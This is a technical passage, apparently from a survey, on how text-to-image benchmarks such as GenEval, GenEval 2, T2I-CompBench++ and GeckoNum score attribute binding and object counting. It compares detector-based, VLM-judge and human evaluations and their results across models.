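The numeracy metric gives partial credit. If a prompt names n kinds of object, each kind earns 1/(2n) points if it appears and another 1/(2n) if its number is right. For "one pear and three knives", n is 2. A picture with one pear and four knives gets 1/4 for the pear, 1/4 for the number of pears and 1/4 for the presence of knives, so it scores 0.75. A model that always drew the right kinds of object but never the right number would score 0.5 on this metric and 0 on GenEval's counting task.

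### Why the scores cannot be compared

*Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) tests six models on both benchmarks. Two, the Infinity models, build an image from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. The scores below are for the most similar parts of the two benchmarks.

| Model | GenEval attribute binding | T2I-CompBench++ colour | GenEval counting | T2I-CompBench++ numeracy |
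|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.093 | 0.407 | 0.438 | 0.506 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.210 | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.504 |
| Flux-Dev | 0.470 | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.613 |
| Flux-Schnell | 0.505 | 0.725 | 0.597 | 0.604 |
| Infinity-2B | 0.590 | 0.741 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Infinity-8B | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.778 | 0.612 |

Flux-Dev scores 0.470 for binding colours on GenEval and 0.746 on T2I-CompBench++, but these scores don't show which test is easier. GenEval reports a share of images, while T2I-CompBench++ averages a product of probabilities, using different prompts and a different checker. There is also no fixed conversion between the two benchmarks' scores. For counting, Stable Diffusion XL scores higher on T2I-CompBench++ than on GenEval, while Flux-Dev scores higher on GenEval. Partial credit on T2I-CompBench++ would produce this pattern, because it raises weak models' scores and narrows the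 gaps between models.

Category names can also be misleading. GenEval's "colours" category covers one coloured object, while T2I-CompBench's "colour" category covers two objects with a colour each, which GenEval calls "attribute binding".

Averages across T2I-CompBench++ categories combine scores measured on different scales. CLIPScore for non-spatial relations ranged from 0.308 to 0.316 across the six models, so it lowers every model's average but hardly affects the ranking. Infinity-8B had the highest average of the six, 0.536, but this does not mean that 54% of its images were correct.

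The two benchmarks agree more on rankings than on scores. Infinity-8B came first overall on both, and Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α came last, while the three models in the middle changed places. Both benchmarks use detectors, so they may share some errors, and six models is a small sample. Shahabadi and colleagues nevertheless take the agreement as a sign that the trends are robust, partly because they describe GenEval as using rules instead of relying heavily on detectors.

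### Separating binding errors from other errors

An image can fail an attribute-binding prompt because an object is missing, the model can't produce the colour, or the colour is on the wrong object, which is the only binding error of the three. Scores on GenEval's other tasks can be used to estimate roughly how much binding errors lower the attribute-binding score. If the other failures were independent and there were no binding errors, the score should be near the two-object score multiplied by the square of the colours score, since both objects must appear and both colours must be right.

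For Stable Diffusion XL, the estimate from Shahabadi and colleagues' figures is 0.664 × 0.862² = 0.49, far above the actual score of 0.210, so binding was a serious problem of its own. The estimate is close to the actual score for Flux-Dev (0.785 × 0.766² = 0.46, against 0.470) and Infinity-8B (0.74, against 0.765), so missing objects and wrong colours are enough to explain the newer models' failures on these short prompts. The estimate is crude, because the tasks use different prompts and the colour check makes mistakes, but the contrast with the older model is large.

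*Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a more direct measurement, comparing prompts for one coloured object with prompts for two. It uses only 35 colours that older Stable Diffusion models could already render, and leaves out objects with a strong colour of their own, such as bananas. Its checker segments each object, groups the pixels by colour and picks the group closest to the requested colour. The object passes if that group's colour is less than 10 from the requested one in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different two colours look.

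Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an accuracy of 0.61 with one object, 0.33 with two objects in similar colours and 0.26 with two in very different colours. FLUX scored 0.56, 0.54 and 0.49 in the same three cases. When Shomer Chai and colleagues accepted either of the prompt's two colours on either object, Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy on very different colours rose to 0.50. Much of its loss therefore came from colours swapping or leaking between the objects, although accepting a second colour also makes a chance match more likely.

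Newer models still make binding errors. Kamath and colleagues found that many attribute errors on GenEval 2's longer prompts occurred when several objects each had their own attributes.

Scores also depend on how finely a benchmark distinguishes colours. GenEval accepts any shade that CLIP classifies as blue, so it can't check whether a model produced the particular blue a designer needs. *GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tests more than 400 colours, including some specified by numerical codes. Its checker masks the object, leaves out parts such as a car's windows, and compares the object's dominant colour with the target and the target's nearest neighbours among the named colours. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 49.8% for a single object and 11.4% when several objects each had a specified colour. Part of that fall would occur without any binding errors, because every colour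 has to be exact.

Butt and colleagues measured pixels because the vision-language models they tried were poor judges of fine shades. On 2,464 computer-rendered images of single objects, the best of seven models correctly answered 49% of yes/no questions for a set of 29 colours, while the pixel method reached 96%. All seven were small open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and the clean renderings suited the pixel method, which depends on a good mask.

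## Asking a vision-language model about each requirement

A detector can only find the kinds of object in its training data, and it may mislabel objects in pictures that look unlike that data. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, GenEval's detector labelled a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO appear in hands and bathrooms while birds appear in the sky. A VLM has no fixed list of classes, so it can answer questions about a plate, a finger or a striped pattern. It can also judge whether a suitcase is under a table without comparing bounding boxes. However, a researcher can see exactly why GenEval's position rule failed an image, but not why a VLM answered "no".

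### Three ways of asking

*TIFA* (2023) addresses a fault of CLIPScore, which gives one number and no reason for it. A language model reads the prompt and writes questions with their expected answers. A VLM then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it answers as expected:

TIFA = (1/N) × Σ [âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is an expected answer, âᵢ is the VLM's answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if not. The benchmark released with the method has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. The prompts come from COCO captions and earlier sets such as DrawBench and PartiPrompts. The image models of 2023 did well on common objects, animals and colours, but struggled to combine several objects, place them correctly and give each one the right activity.

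TIFA depends on the language model's questions, which may leave out part of a long prompt or misstate its meaning. Some questions also make no sense if the answer to an earlier one was "no". If a picture for "three red cups left of a plate" has no plate, the question "Are the cups left of the plate?" has no proper answer, but the picture still gains a point if the VLM answers "yes".

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) deals with this by recording which questions depend on which. If there is no plate, the method skips every question that presupposes one. When a skipped question counts as failed, the score is

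score = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ × Π aⱼ

where aᵢ is now 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the product runs over the questions j that question i depends on. The picture without a plate gets 3/5. *Imag-Eval* criticises this kind of scoring because it penalises a missing object twice and hides where the model went wrong. But leaving skipped questions out of the average has a cost too. Suppose the prompt asks for a blue plate. An image with no plate would score 3/4, while one with a green plate on the wrong side would score only 4/6, so the model would do better by not drawing the plate at all.

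VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), needs no generated questions. It puts the whole prompt into one: 'Does this figure show "three red cups left of a plate"? Please answer yes or no.' Before a VLM produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could produce next. VQAScore takes the probability of "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

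VQAScore preserves the VLM's uncertainty by distinguishing a "yes" with probability 0.55 from one with probability 0.99, whereas TIFA gives a full point to any expected answer, however close the VLM was to answering differently. But VQAScore requires the VLM to weigh every requirement at once. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue in *EvalMuse-40K*, a collection of 40,000 images with human labels for each element of the prompt, that VQAScore's simple question handles fine detail badly.

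### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2, released in December 2025, combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. Kamath and colleagues built it after finding that the best models had nearly saturated the original GenEval. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from three to ten atoms, and each prompt names one to three kinds of object. For two kinds, the template is roughly

`{number or "a"} {attribute} {object} {relation or "and"} {number or "a"} {attribute} {object}`

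The vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them from COCO, and 18 attributes: nine colours, five materials and four other properties, such as "striped". It also includes six positions, three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over") and the numbers two to seven. A program combines these at random to produce prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Verbs only connect animals.

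Because a program assembles the prompt, it can also write a question for every requirement. Meta's published code includes the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven atoms and seven questions. Three are about whether there are any bicycles, how many there are and whether they are white. Three similar ones are about the cows, and the last is about whether the bicycles are in front of the cows. The code has no rule for skipping dependent questions, so an image without cows can lose points on four of the seven. The word "a" isn't an atom, but the benchmark still checks that the model drew only one of that object, so some prompts have more questions than atoms.

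Soft-TIFA, the metric for GenEval 2, uses Qwen3-VL-8B as its judge and takes the probability of each expected answer. For a number, the code adds up the probabilities of different ways of writing it, such as "four", "Four" and "4". The metric then averages the probabilities p₁ to p_N in two ways:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs" and the judge gives 0.98 for "pigs", 0.95 for "pink" and 0.30 for "three". The arithmetic mean is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.65. The product is 0.28, which would be the probability that the whole image is right if the judge's probabilities were accurate and independent.

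Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms a model gets right, and the geometric mean to estimate how many whole prompts it gets right. The geometric mean penalises one bad atom more heavily, but it is not the probability of a perfect image, because taking the N-th root puts the result back on the scale of a single atom. The difference grows as prompts get longer. If nine atoms of ten have a probability of 0.98 and the last has 0.05, the image almost certainly contains an error. The product of the probabilities is 0.04, but the geometric mean is 0.73.

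### What human annotators found

Annotators judged images from eight models on half of the benchmark, ticking each atom that the image satisfied. One person judged each image, because all three annotators in a pilot had agreed on 91% of 200 cases. The table gives the human scores in per cent beside the two Soft-TIFA means. Bagel, an open model from ByteDance, reasons in text before it generates an image.

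| Model | Atoms, human | Arithmetic mean | Strict, human | Geometric mean | Strict, human, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | 50.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 15.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 | 19.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 29.5 |
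| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 32.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4% of the atoms but only 31.0% of whole prompts. The best strict score, 35.8%, came from Qwen-Image after GPT-4o had expanded the prompts to as many as 110 words. This expansion nearly doubled the score of Flux.1-dev but hardly changed Gemini's. No model did worse with the much longer prompts, which fits *Imag-Eval*'s finding that difficulty depends mainly on the number of objects and constraints, not on length.

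The skills differed widely in difficulty. These are the human-judged percentages for the four strongest models:

| Skill | Flux.1-dev | Bagel | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 88.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Attributes | 68.3 | 75.9 | 85.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| Verbs | 44.4 | 57.8 | 71.1 | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| Counts | 55.6 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 62.9 |
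| Positions | 37.0 | 50.6 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 54.5 |

On average, the models did worst on positions, then counts. Qwen-Image and Gemini almost never left an object out, but they got about three in ten counts wrong. The verb results are less certain than the others. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that annotators judged only 45 verbs per model.

### How small errors add up

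If Gemini met each atom 84.4% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all n atoms in a prompt would be 0.844ⁿ. The table compares this prediction with the human verdicts, in per cent.

| Atoms | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 36 |
| Human strict score | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 31 |

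Independent errors would therefore give about 36% over this mix of lengths, so accumulated errors account for most of the drop from 84.4% to 31.0%. The prediction is close up to six atoms, but Gemini did worse than predicted at all four lengths from seven atoms up. Each length has only about 50 images, so any one of these figures could be ten points off by chance, but all four would probably not be off in the same direction.

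Part of the shortfall may come from the mix of skills, because a prompt with several hard atoms is less likely to succeed than the average rate implies. This effect looks small, though, since multiplying Gemini's rates for the seven atoms in the bicycle prompt gives 28%, close to the 31% in the table. The rest could come from interference between requirements, which Vatsa and colleagues expect, or from larger numbers or more crowded scenes in the long prompts. The published scores can't separate these causes.

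Weaker models scored higher than the same calculation predicts. Flux.1-dev scored 15.3%, compared with a predicted 11%. When errors cluster in difficult prompts, more of the easy prompts have no errors, which raises the strict score.

By the same calculation, a model with independent errors would need to meet 93.3% of atoms to get half of all ten-atom prompts right, and about 99% to get 90% of them right.

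### Ranking images and estimating success

Kamath and colleagues tested Soft-TIFA by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, Soft-TIFA reached 94.5% using the geometric mean and 93.0% using the arithmetic mean, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. VQAScore did worse on images made from rewritten prompts (90.5%) than on images made from the original prompts (93.5%), while the geometric mean stayed at about 94% on both.

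These figures are good but partly reflect the design of the benchmark. Short prompts succeed far more often than long ones, so a metric can score well without using the image. On Gemini's results in the table above, ranking images by the number of atoms in their prompts, fewest first, would reach an AUROC of about 75%. The baseline for the 94.5% is therefore closer to 75% than to the 50% expected by chance.

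Soft-TIFA's advantage over VQAScore also depends on the judge. Soft-TIFA did better with three generations of Qwen models, but VQAScore was slightly ahead with GPT-4o, at 91.2% against 90.6%. Kamath and colleagues recommend open judges partly because GPT-4o can change without notice. They also found that VQAScore agrees less well with people on images from models newer than its judge.

A high AUROC means that better images tend to get higher scores, but a score of 44.6 doesn't necessarily correspond to 44.6% correct images. The geometric mean was higher than the human strict score for all eight models, by 2.7 to 13.6 points, as expected from taking the N-th root. The excess varies enough to distort comparisons between models. Gemini led Qwen-Image by 4.2 points in the human scores but by 10.8 points in the geometric mean. The geometric mean also ranked Flux.1-dev below Stable Diffusion 3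 and 3.5, whereas people ranked it slightly above both.

The arithmetic mean came much closer to human scores, within two points for the six strongest models. But an accurate average can hide a large error in one skill. The judge gave the four strongest models an average of 31.4 on verbs, while human annotators gave them 65.0. A researcher relying on Soft-TIFA would conclude that verbs were by far these models' weakest skill, but human annotators scored the models lower on positions than on verbs.

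### Failures that VLM judges miss

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested how often VLM judges detect 27 "failure modes", including errors in counting, negation, rendered text and human anatomy. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each failure mode. Five image models generated pictures for the prompts, and people labelled whether each picture contained the failure.

Their own judge uses a language model to turn the prompt into a question suited to the failure mode, such as "How many dogs are in this image?". A VLM answers the question without seeing the prompt, and the language model checks the answer against the prompt. This judge agreed with people 67.4% of the time. VQAScore, with a pass mark of 0.9, agreed 57.7% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

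VQAScore agreed with people most often on colour binding, at 84%, but less than 30% of the time on both short and long rendered text. Agreement that low on yes/no judgements implies a bias. Since most of these images contained errors, VQAScore was evidently accepting text that people had marked wrong.

Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance from their own judge on counting and long text, but in their main results, people marked every image from all five models in both categories as a fail. A judge that always answered "fail" would agree with them perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the judge can recognise a correct count or sentence. On surreal scenes, the judge disagreed with people more than half the time, although people may also disagree with one another about those scenes.

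The VLMs often overlooked distorted bodies, and when they noticed one, they sometimes explained it as an optical illusion. They also had trouble with physical consequences. When a prompt describes a person hitting a drum covered in sand, a correct picture shows sand flying up. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew this, but VQAScore gave its picture 0.909, lower than two incorrect pictures that scored 0.954 and 0.967. The incorrect pictures contained everything the prompt named, which seems to raise the score when the VLM is asked a single question about the whole prompt.

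For some failure modes, the VLM was more likely to confirm that an image was right when it was given the original prompt. VQAScore always includes the prompt. Soft-TIFA includes less of it. Its counting questions, such as "How many cows are in the image?", don't reveal the expected number, but its other questions, such as "Are the cows plastic?", reveal the expected answer because it is always "yes". However, when Han and colleagues asked a positive and a negative version of each question, including the prompt's context improved agreement with people. The two results are compatible if the negative version offsets the VLM's tendency to answer "yes".

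Adding more questions about the prompt won't catch malformed objects, such as a cow with five legs. Even recent models produce these. In *Imag-Eval*, human annotators found missing parts, extra limbs or impossible arrangements in 32% of images from Gemini 3.1 Flash on prompts that combined all the skills tested. To catch such errors, *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) trains a small VLM to write a second set of questions about the objects in the picture and how well formed they are. The training examples come from a larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, not from people, so the small VLM may overlook the same flaws that the larger one does.

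### Scores in 2026

The newer results on GenEval 2 are geometric means from a VLM judge, so they are comparable with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's score of 44.6 but not with its score of 31.0. Two open models score lower than Gemini on their own and much higher as part of a larger system. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the first four rows below in *GEMS*, and the last row comes from *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026).

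| Set-up | Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Rewritten prompt | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Search over several images | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| GEMS: check, rewrite and try again | 63.5 | 70.4 |
| Agent that revisits earlier attempts | 74.4 | 84.3 |

GEMS first splits the prompt into yes/no requirements. A vision-language model, Kimi K2.5, checks each image against them and rewrites the prompt if the image fails any, for up to five rounds. With this loop, the 6-billion-parameter Z-Image-Turbo scored higher than Google's Nano Banana 2, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

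Making several attempts accounts for only part of the gain, since the search over several images added about 13 points and the full loop added 32 to 41. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) also finds that GEMS beats retrying alone on GenEval 2. It attributes this to rewriting and planning on long prompts, but notes that differences in seeds and prompt subsets complicate the comparison. Other qualities improve less. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), which also places an image model inside an agent, reports larger gains on GenEval 2 than on Qwen-Image-Bench and another broad benchmark.

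The 84.3 in the last row doesn't mean that 84% of the images were right. The agent behind it uses Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also GenEval 2's standard judge, so the judge may miss the same errors that the agent misses. The choice of judge can also change a score considerably. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Qwen-Image-2512 on its own scored 31.8 with the standard judge and 48.8 with InternVL3.5-38B.

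## Counting

GenEval 2 prompts include at most seven of any object. Benchmarks devoted to counting include up to 100 objects and are designed to separate the number from a prompt's other requirements.

### What counts as five cups

To check an image of "five cups", a benchmark has to specify the number, the class of object and how to treat anything else in the picture. "Five" usually means exactly five, so a sixth cup makes the image wrong, but a spoon doesn't. A prompt with two kinds of object needs a separate count for each. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for three cats and two dogs that produces five cats, which is the right total but the wrong number of each animal.

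The benchmark also needs a rule for objects that overlap or run off the edge of the picture. NumBench's annotators counted merged objects separately if they could make out separate bodies, and included a cropped object only if it was clearly a distinct instance. In GeckoNum, an earlier benchmark, annotators could enter a range such as 1–2 or a fraction such as 2.5. A picture with four whole cups and one mostly hidden behind a jug could therefore pass under one set of instructions and fail under another.

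### Exact matches and average errors

Suppose a prompt asks for r objects and the picture contains p. Exact accuracy is the share of images where p = r, and the mean absolute error is the average of |p − r|. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, use both, along with a tolerance accuracy that accepts any count within two of the request. *NumBench* divides each error by the number requested, so being one off matters more for three cups than for thirty. These invented counts show how much the measures can disagree:

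| Requested | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 20 | Exact | Within two | Mean error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 22 | 0% | 100% | 1.2 | 0.17 |

Model A is better for a worksheet that needs exactly five apples, and Model B is better for a crowd of roughly twenty people. A single image can also dominate the mean error, as the last picture does with 20 of Model A's 28 extra objects.

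When a prompt asks for more than ten objects, exact accuracy and relative error are both hard to interpret. Exact accuracy is low both for a model that roughly follows the requested number and for one that ignores it. Relative error can be lower for the model that ignores it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, calculate that a model that always drew sixteen objects would have a mean relative error of 0.27 on requests above ten. Two simulated models whose counts were randomly scattered around the requested number had errors of 0.25 and 0.38.

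They instead keep the starting noise fixed and change only the number in the prompt. Among pairs of images whose counts differ, they record how often the prompt with the larger number produced more objects. A model that ignores the number should score about 0.5 on this "order" measure, and a model that counts perfectly scores 1.

### GeckoNum

Kajić, Wiles and colleagues introduced GeckoNum in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024). It has 1,386 prompts of 12 types. Seven types cover exact numbers, two cover approximate quantities or zero, and three cover parts and fractions. The researchers tested DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, four versions of Google's Imagen, two of Google's Muse and four of Stable Diffusion, using five seeds per prompt.

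Five people annotated each of the 52,721 images without seeing the prompt. For exact numbers, they typed how many of each object they saw, and the most common answer became the image's count. For approximate quantities, they chose the description that best fit the image, and for parts and fractions they answered yes/no questions. At least three of the five agreed in over 96% of cases.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models, on a subset of prompts with numbers no higher than four.

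| Prompt type | Example | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney v6 | Muse-B | Stable Diffusion 3 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and noun | 7 kangaroos | 76 | 83 | 73 | 82 | 10 |
| With a colour | 4 green bottles | 79 | 84 | 69 | 75 | 25 |
| In a sentence | There is 1 fish | 66 | 67 | 79 | 69 | 20 |
| Two nouns | four axolotls and three cookies | 48 | 44 | 67 | 42 | 20 |
| Two nouns with colours | one black cat and 1 black apple | 48 | 46 | 56 | 50 | 20 |
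| Three nouns | 2 parsnips, 3 coconuts and one seahorse | 52 | 43 | 57 | 41 | 20 |
| With a position | three cats above one manatee | 40 | 33 | 42 | 28 | 20 |
| Approximate, one noun | many books on a shelf | 66 | 47 | 42 | 48 | 33 |
| Approximate, two nouns | fewer tables than pencils | 40 | 29 | 16 | 26 | 20 |
| Simple fractions | a pizza cut into 3 slices | 50 | 53 | 56 | 52 | 50 |
| Broken objects | two forks, one of them in two pieces | 46 | 45 | 33 | 44 | 50 |
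| Complex fractions | a pencil, half red and half blue | 48 | 32 | 21 | 32 | 50 |

Adding a second kind of object to a prompt lowered the scores of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 by about 40 percentage points each, but Muse-B's by only six. Zero was the hardest quantity in the one-noun approximate prompts. On prompts such as one for a watermelon with no seeds, DALL-E 3 succeeded 48% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3 succeeded 5% of the time. The scores for fractions are less informative because some prompts led to only two relevant questions, one of which was whether the object was present. A model could therefore score 50% on a prompt for part of an apple by drawing a whole one.

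Accuracy fell quickly as the requested number rose. On the simplest prompts, DALL-E 3 drew the right number of objects 94% of the time when asked for one, 76% for two, 67% for three and 44% for four. For each number from six up, it was right in at most 18% of images. Most of its errors were drawing too many objects, and when the prompt asked for ten, 84% of its images had more than ten. Across all the exact-number prompts, DALL-E 3 was the most accurate model at 45.2%, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the least accurate at 20.3%.

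Ten of the 12 models were also more accurate when the prompt used number words instead of digits, and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones.

### T2ICountBench

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) introduces T2ICountBench, which isolates counting by asking for only one kind of object per prompt. A typical prompt is "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style." The numbers run from 1 to 15, always written as digits, and the scenes and styles vary. Each of 15 models received 525 prompts.

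Five graduate students judged the images. A model passed a prompt if at least one of its four images had the right number. This rule is generous, since a model that got each image right 20% of the time, independently, would pass 59% of prompts. The judges' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several annotators) of 0.58.

Even so, the best model, Google's Imagen 3, passed only 43% of the prompts. The models passed roughly 60% to 80% of prompts for one to five objects and 10% to 30% for six to ten. For 11 to 15, only Imagen 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Tencent's Hunyuan exceeded 10%.

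Guo and colleagues then tried four ways of rewording the request, using one plain style and one home scene. The average score was 42% with the original wording, 34% with a grid, 26% with multiplication ("3 times 4 watermelons"), 23% with addition and 20% with stated positions. This test is too narrow to support the title's claim that refinement cannot help. People seldom describe a picture as "3 times 4 watermelons", so the odd wording may explain some of the drop, and testing four fixed templates can't rule out better ones.

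### Counting in newer models

GeckoNum covers models from 2023 and 2024, and T2ICountBench covers those available in early 2025. Later in 2025, Zhao and colleagues reran GeckoNum's simplest prompts on newer models and had people count the objects. The table gives the percentage of images with exactly the requested number of objects, based on 80 images for each number up to five and 40 for each number above five.

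| Number requested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 71 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 13 |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | 88 | 95 | 83 | 76 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 20 | 53 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO | 98 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 44 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4o was nearly perfect up to four objects, clearly better than DALL-E 3. Two of the models did better at nine objects than at eight, possibly because nine fit into a three-by-three grid. The third model was further trained with rewards for small counts, and its accuracy fell from 95% at four objects to 44% at five. A benchmark that stops at four, as GenEval does, would rank it above GPT-4o at that count and not detect the drop at five.

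Yue and Vance tested five open models in November 2026, including FLUX.2 [klein], released that year. People counted the objects in each image without seeing the prompt. The last row shows a simulated model whose counts vary randomly around the correct number.

| Model | Order, 2–8 objects | Order, 12–25 objects | Exact, 12–30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
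| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Simulated rough counter | 0.85–0.92 | 0.72–0.80 | 5–7% |

All five models adjust how many objects they draw when the requested number is small. When asked for more than ten, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between four and nine objects regardless of the number requested, while the typical counts from FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image grew to between 16 and 20. The test used only 16 kinds of object and one seed, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Qwen-Image, a 2025 model, was also run in a compressed form and below its recommended resolution.

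*NumBench* also covers commercial systems, but its results are harder to date. Wadhwa and colleagues collected the commercial images between January 2025 and July 2026, and those labelled OpenAI come from DALL-E 3. The benchmark's score is one minus the relative error, not the share of correct images. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 on one kind of object at counts of 1 to 25, and none exceeded 0.16 at counts of 76 to 100. Half the prompts ask for flaws such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use.

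On the same single-category prompts for 1 to 25 objects, FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.560 and the much older Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.553. Either the newer model has barely improved at counting, or the score doesn't reflect its improvement. Yue and Vance's results favour the second explanation, although they tested a different version of FLUX.2.

### Counting by software

Besides detectors and VLMs, researchers can use specialised counting models. Some mark a point on each object, and others estimate a density map whose values add up to the count. A density map can handle crowds where bounding boxes overlap, but like a VLM's answer, it doesn't show exactly which objects were counted.

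The table shows how often several counters gave the exact number of objects in images where researchers knew the true count. The composites are grids of cut-out objects that were chosen so that SAM 3 could recognise them, which makes them an easy test. CountGD is a specialised counter.

| Counter | Images | Objects | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 (detector) | clean composites | 12 / 20 / 30 | 90% / 83% / 83% |
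| Grounding DINO (detector) | clean composites | 12 / 20 / 30 | 85% / 75% / 40% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | clean composites | 12 / 20 / 30 | 69% / 60% / 40% |
| CountGD | line drawings | 2–10 | 98% |
| CountGD | cluttered scenes | 2–10 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (VLM) | line drawings | 2–10 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (VLM) | cluttered scenes | 2–10 | 70% |

Generated crowds are harder for detectors to count than composites. In Yue and Vance's tests with ordinary prompts, SAM 3 matched the human count on 31% to 67% of images, depending on the image model, and undercounted by 0.8 to 3.2 objects on average. Such errors can reverse a result. When prompts asked FLUX.2 [klein] for 25 objects instead of 12, Grounding DINO found fewer objects in the images, while people found more.

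Changing the confidence threshold helps only partly. GenEval's higher threshold for counting suits small numbers, but the detector is more likely to miss objects when there are many. *NumBench* therefore lowers its threshold from 0.7 for up to three requested objects to 0.3 for ten or more, but this makes the count depend on the number in the prompt. Its main score also adds up confidences instead of counting boxes. If a picture correctly shows ten cups and each is detected with a confidence of 0.8, they count as eight and the picture loses a fifth of its score.

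People also struggle to count large numbers of objects. In *NumBench*, agreement between annotators fell from a kappa of 0.82 for 1 to 25 objects to 0.33 for 76 to 100, and the correlation between detectors and people fell from above 0.8 to about 0.4. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat counts above 50 as a stress test.

### Why image models miscount

Some explanations are still conjectures. Vatsa and colleagues argue that the attention mechanism in these models processes everything in parallel and has no step that counts objects one by one. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Guo and colleagues blame CLIP, which many older models use to read the prompt and which is itself poor at counting, but they acknowledge that models with stronger text encoders miscount too. Yue and Vance found that a simple statistical model could put large numbers in the right order from CLIP's output in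 Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 89% of the time, so in that model, at least, the text encoder doesn't simply lose the number.

Models may also miscount because captions in their training data mention large counts less often. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate on numbers that appear more often in web captions. To test whether frequency is the cause, they trained small models from scratch on rendered scenes of one to ten spheres. Making large counts rare had little effect compared with the size of the dataset and the complexity of the scenes. With 2,000 images the models memorised the examples, with 10,000 or 50,000 they counted badly, and with 100,000 their counting improved. Placing the spheres on a grid improved accuracy at every dataset size.

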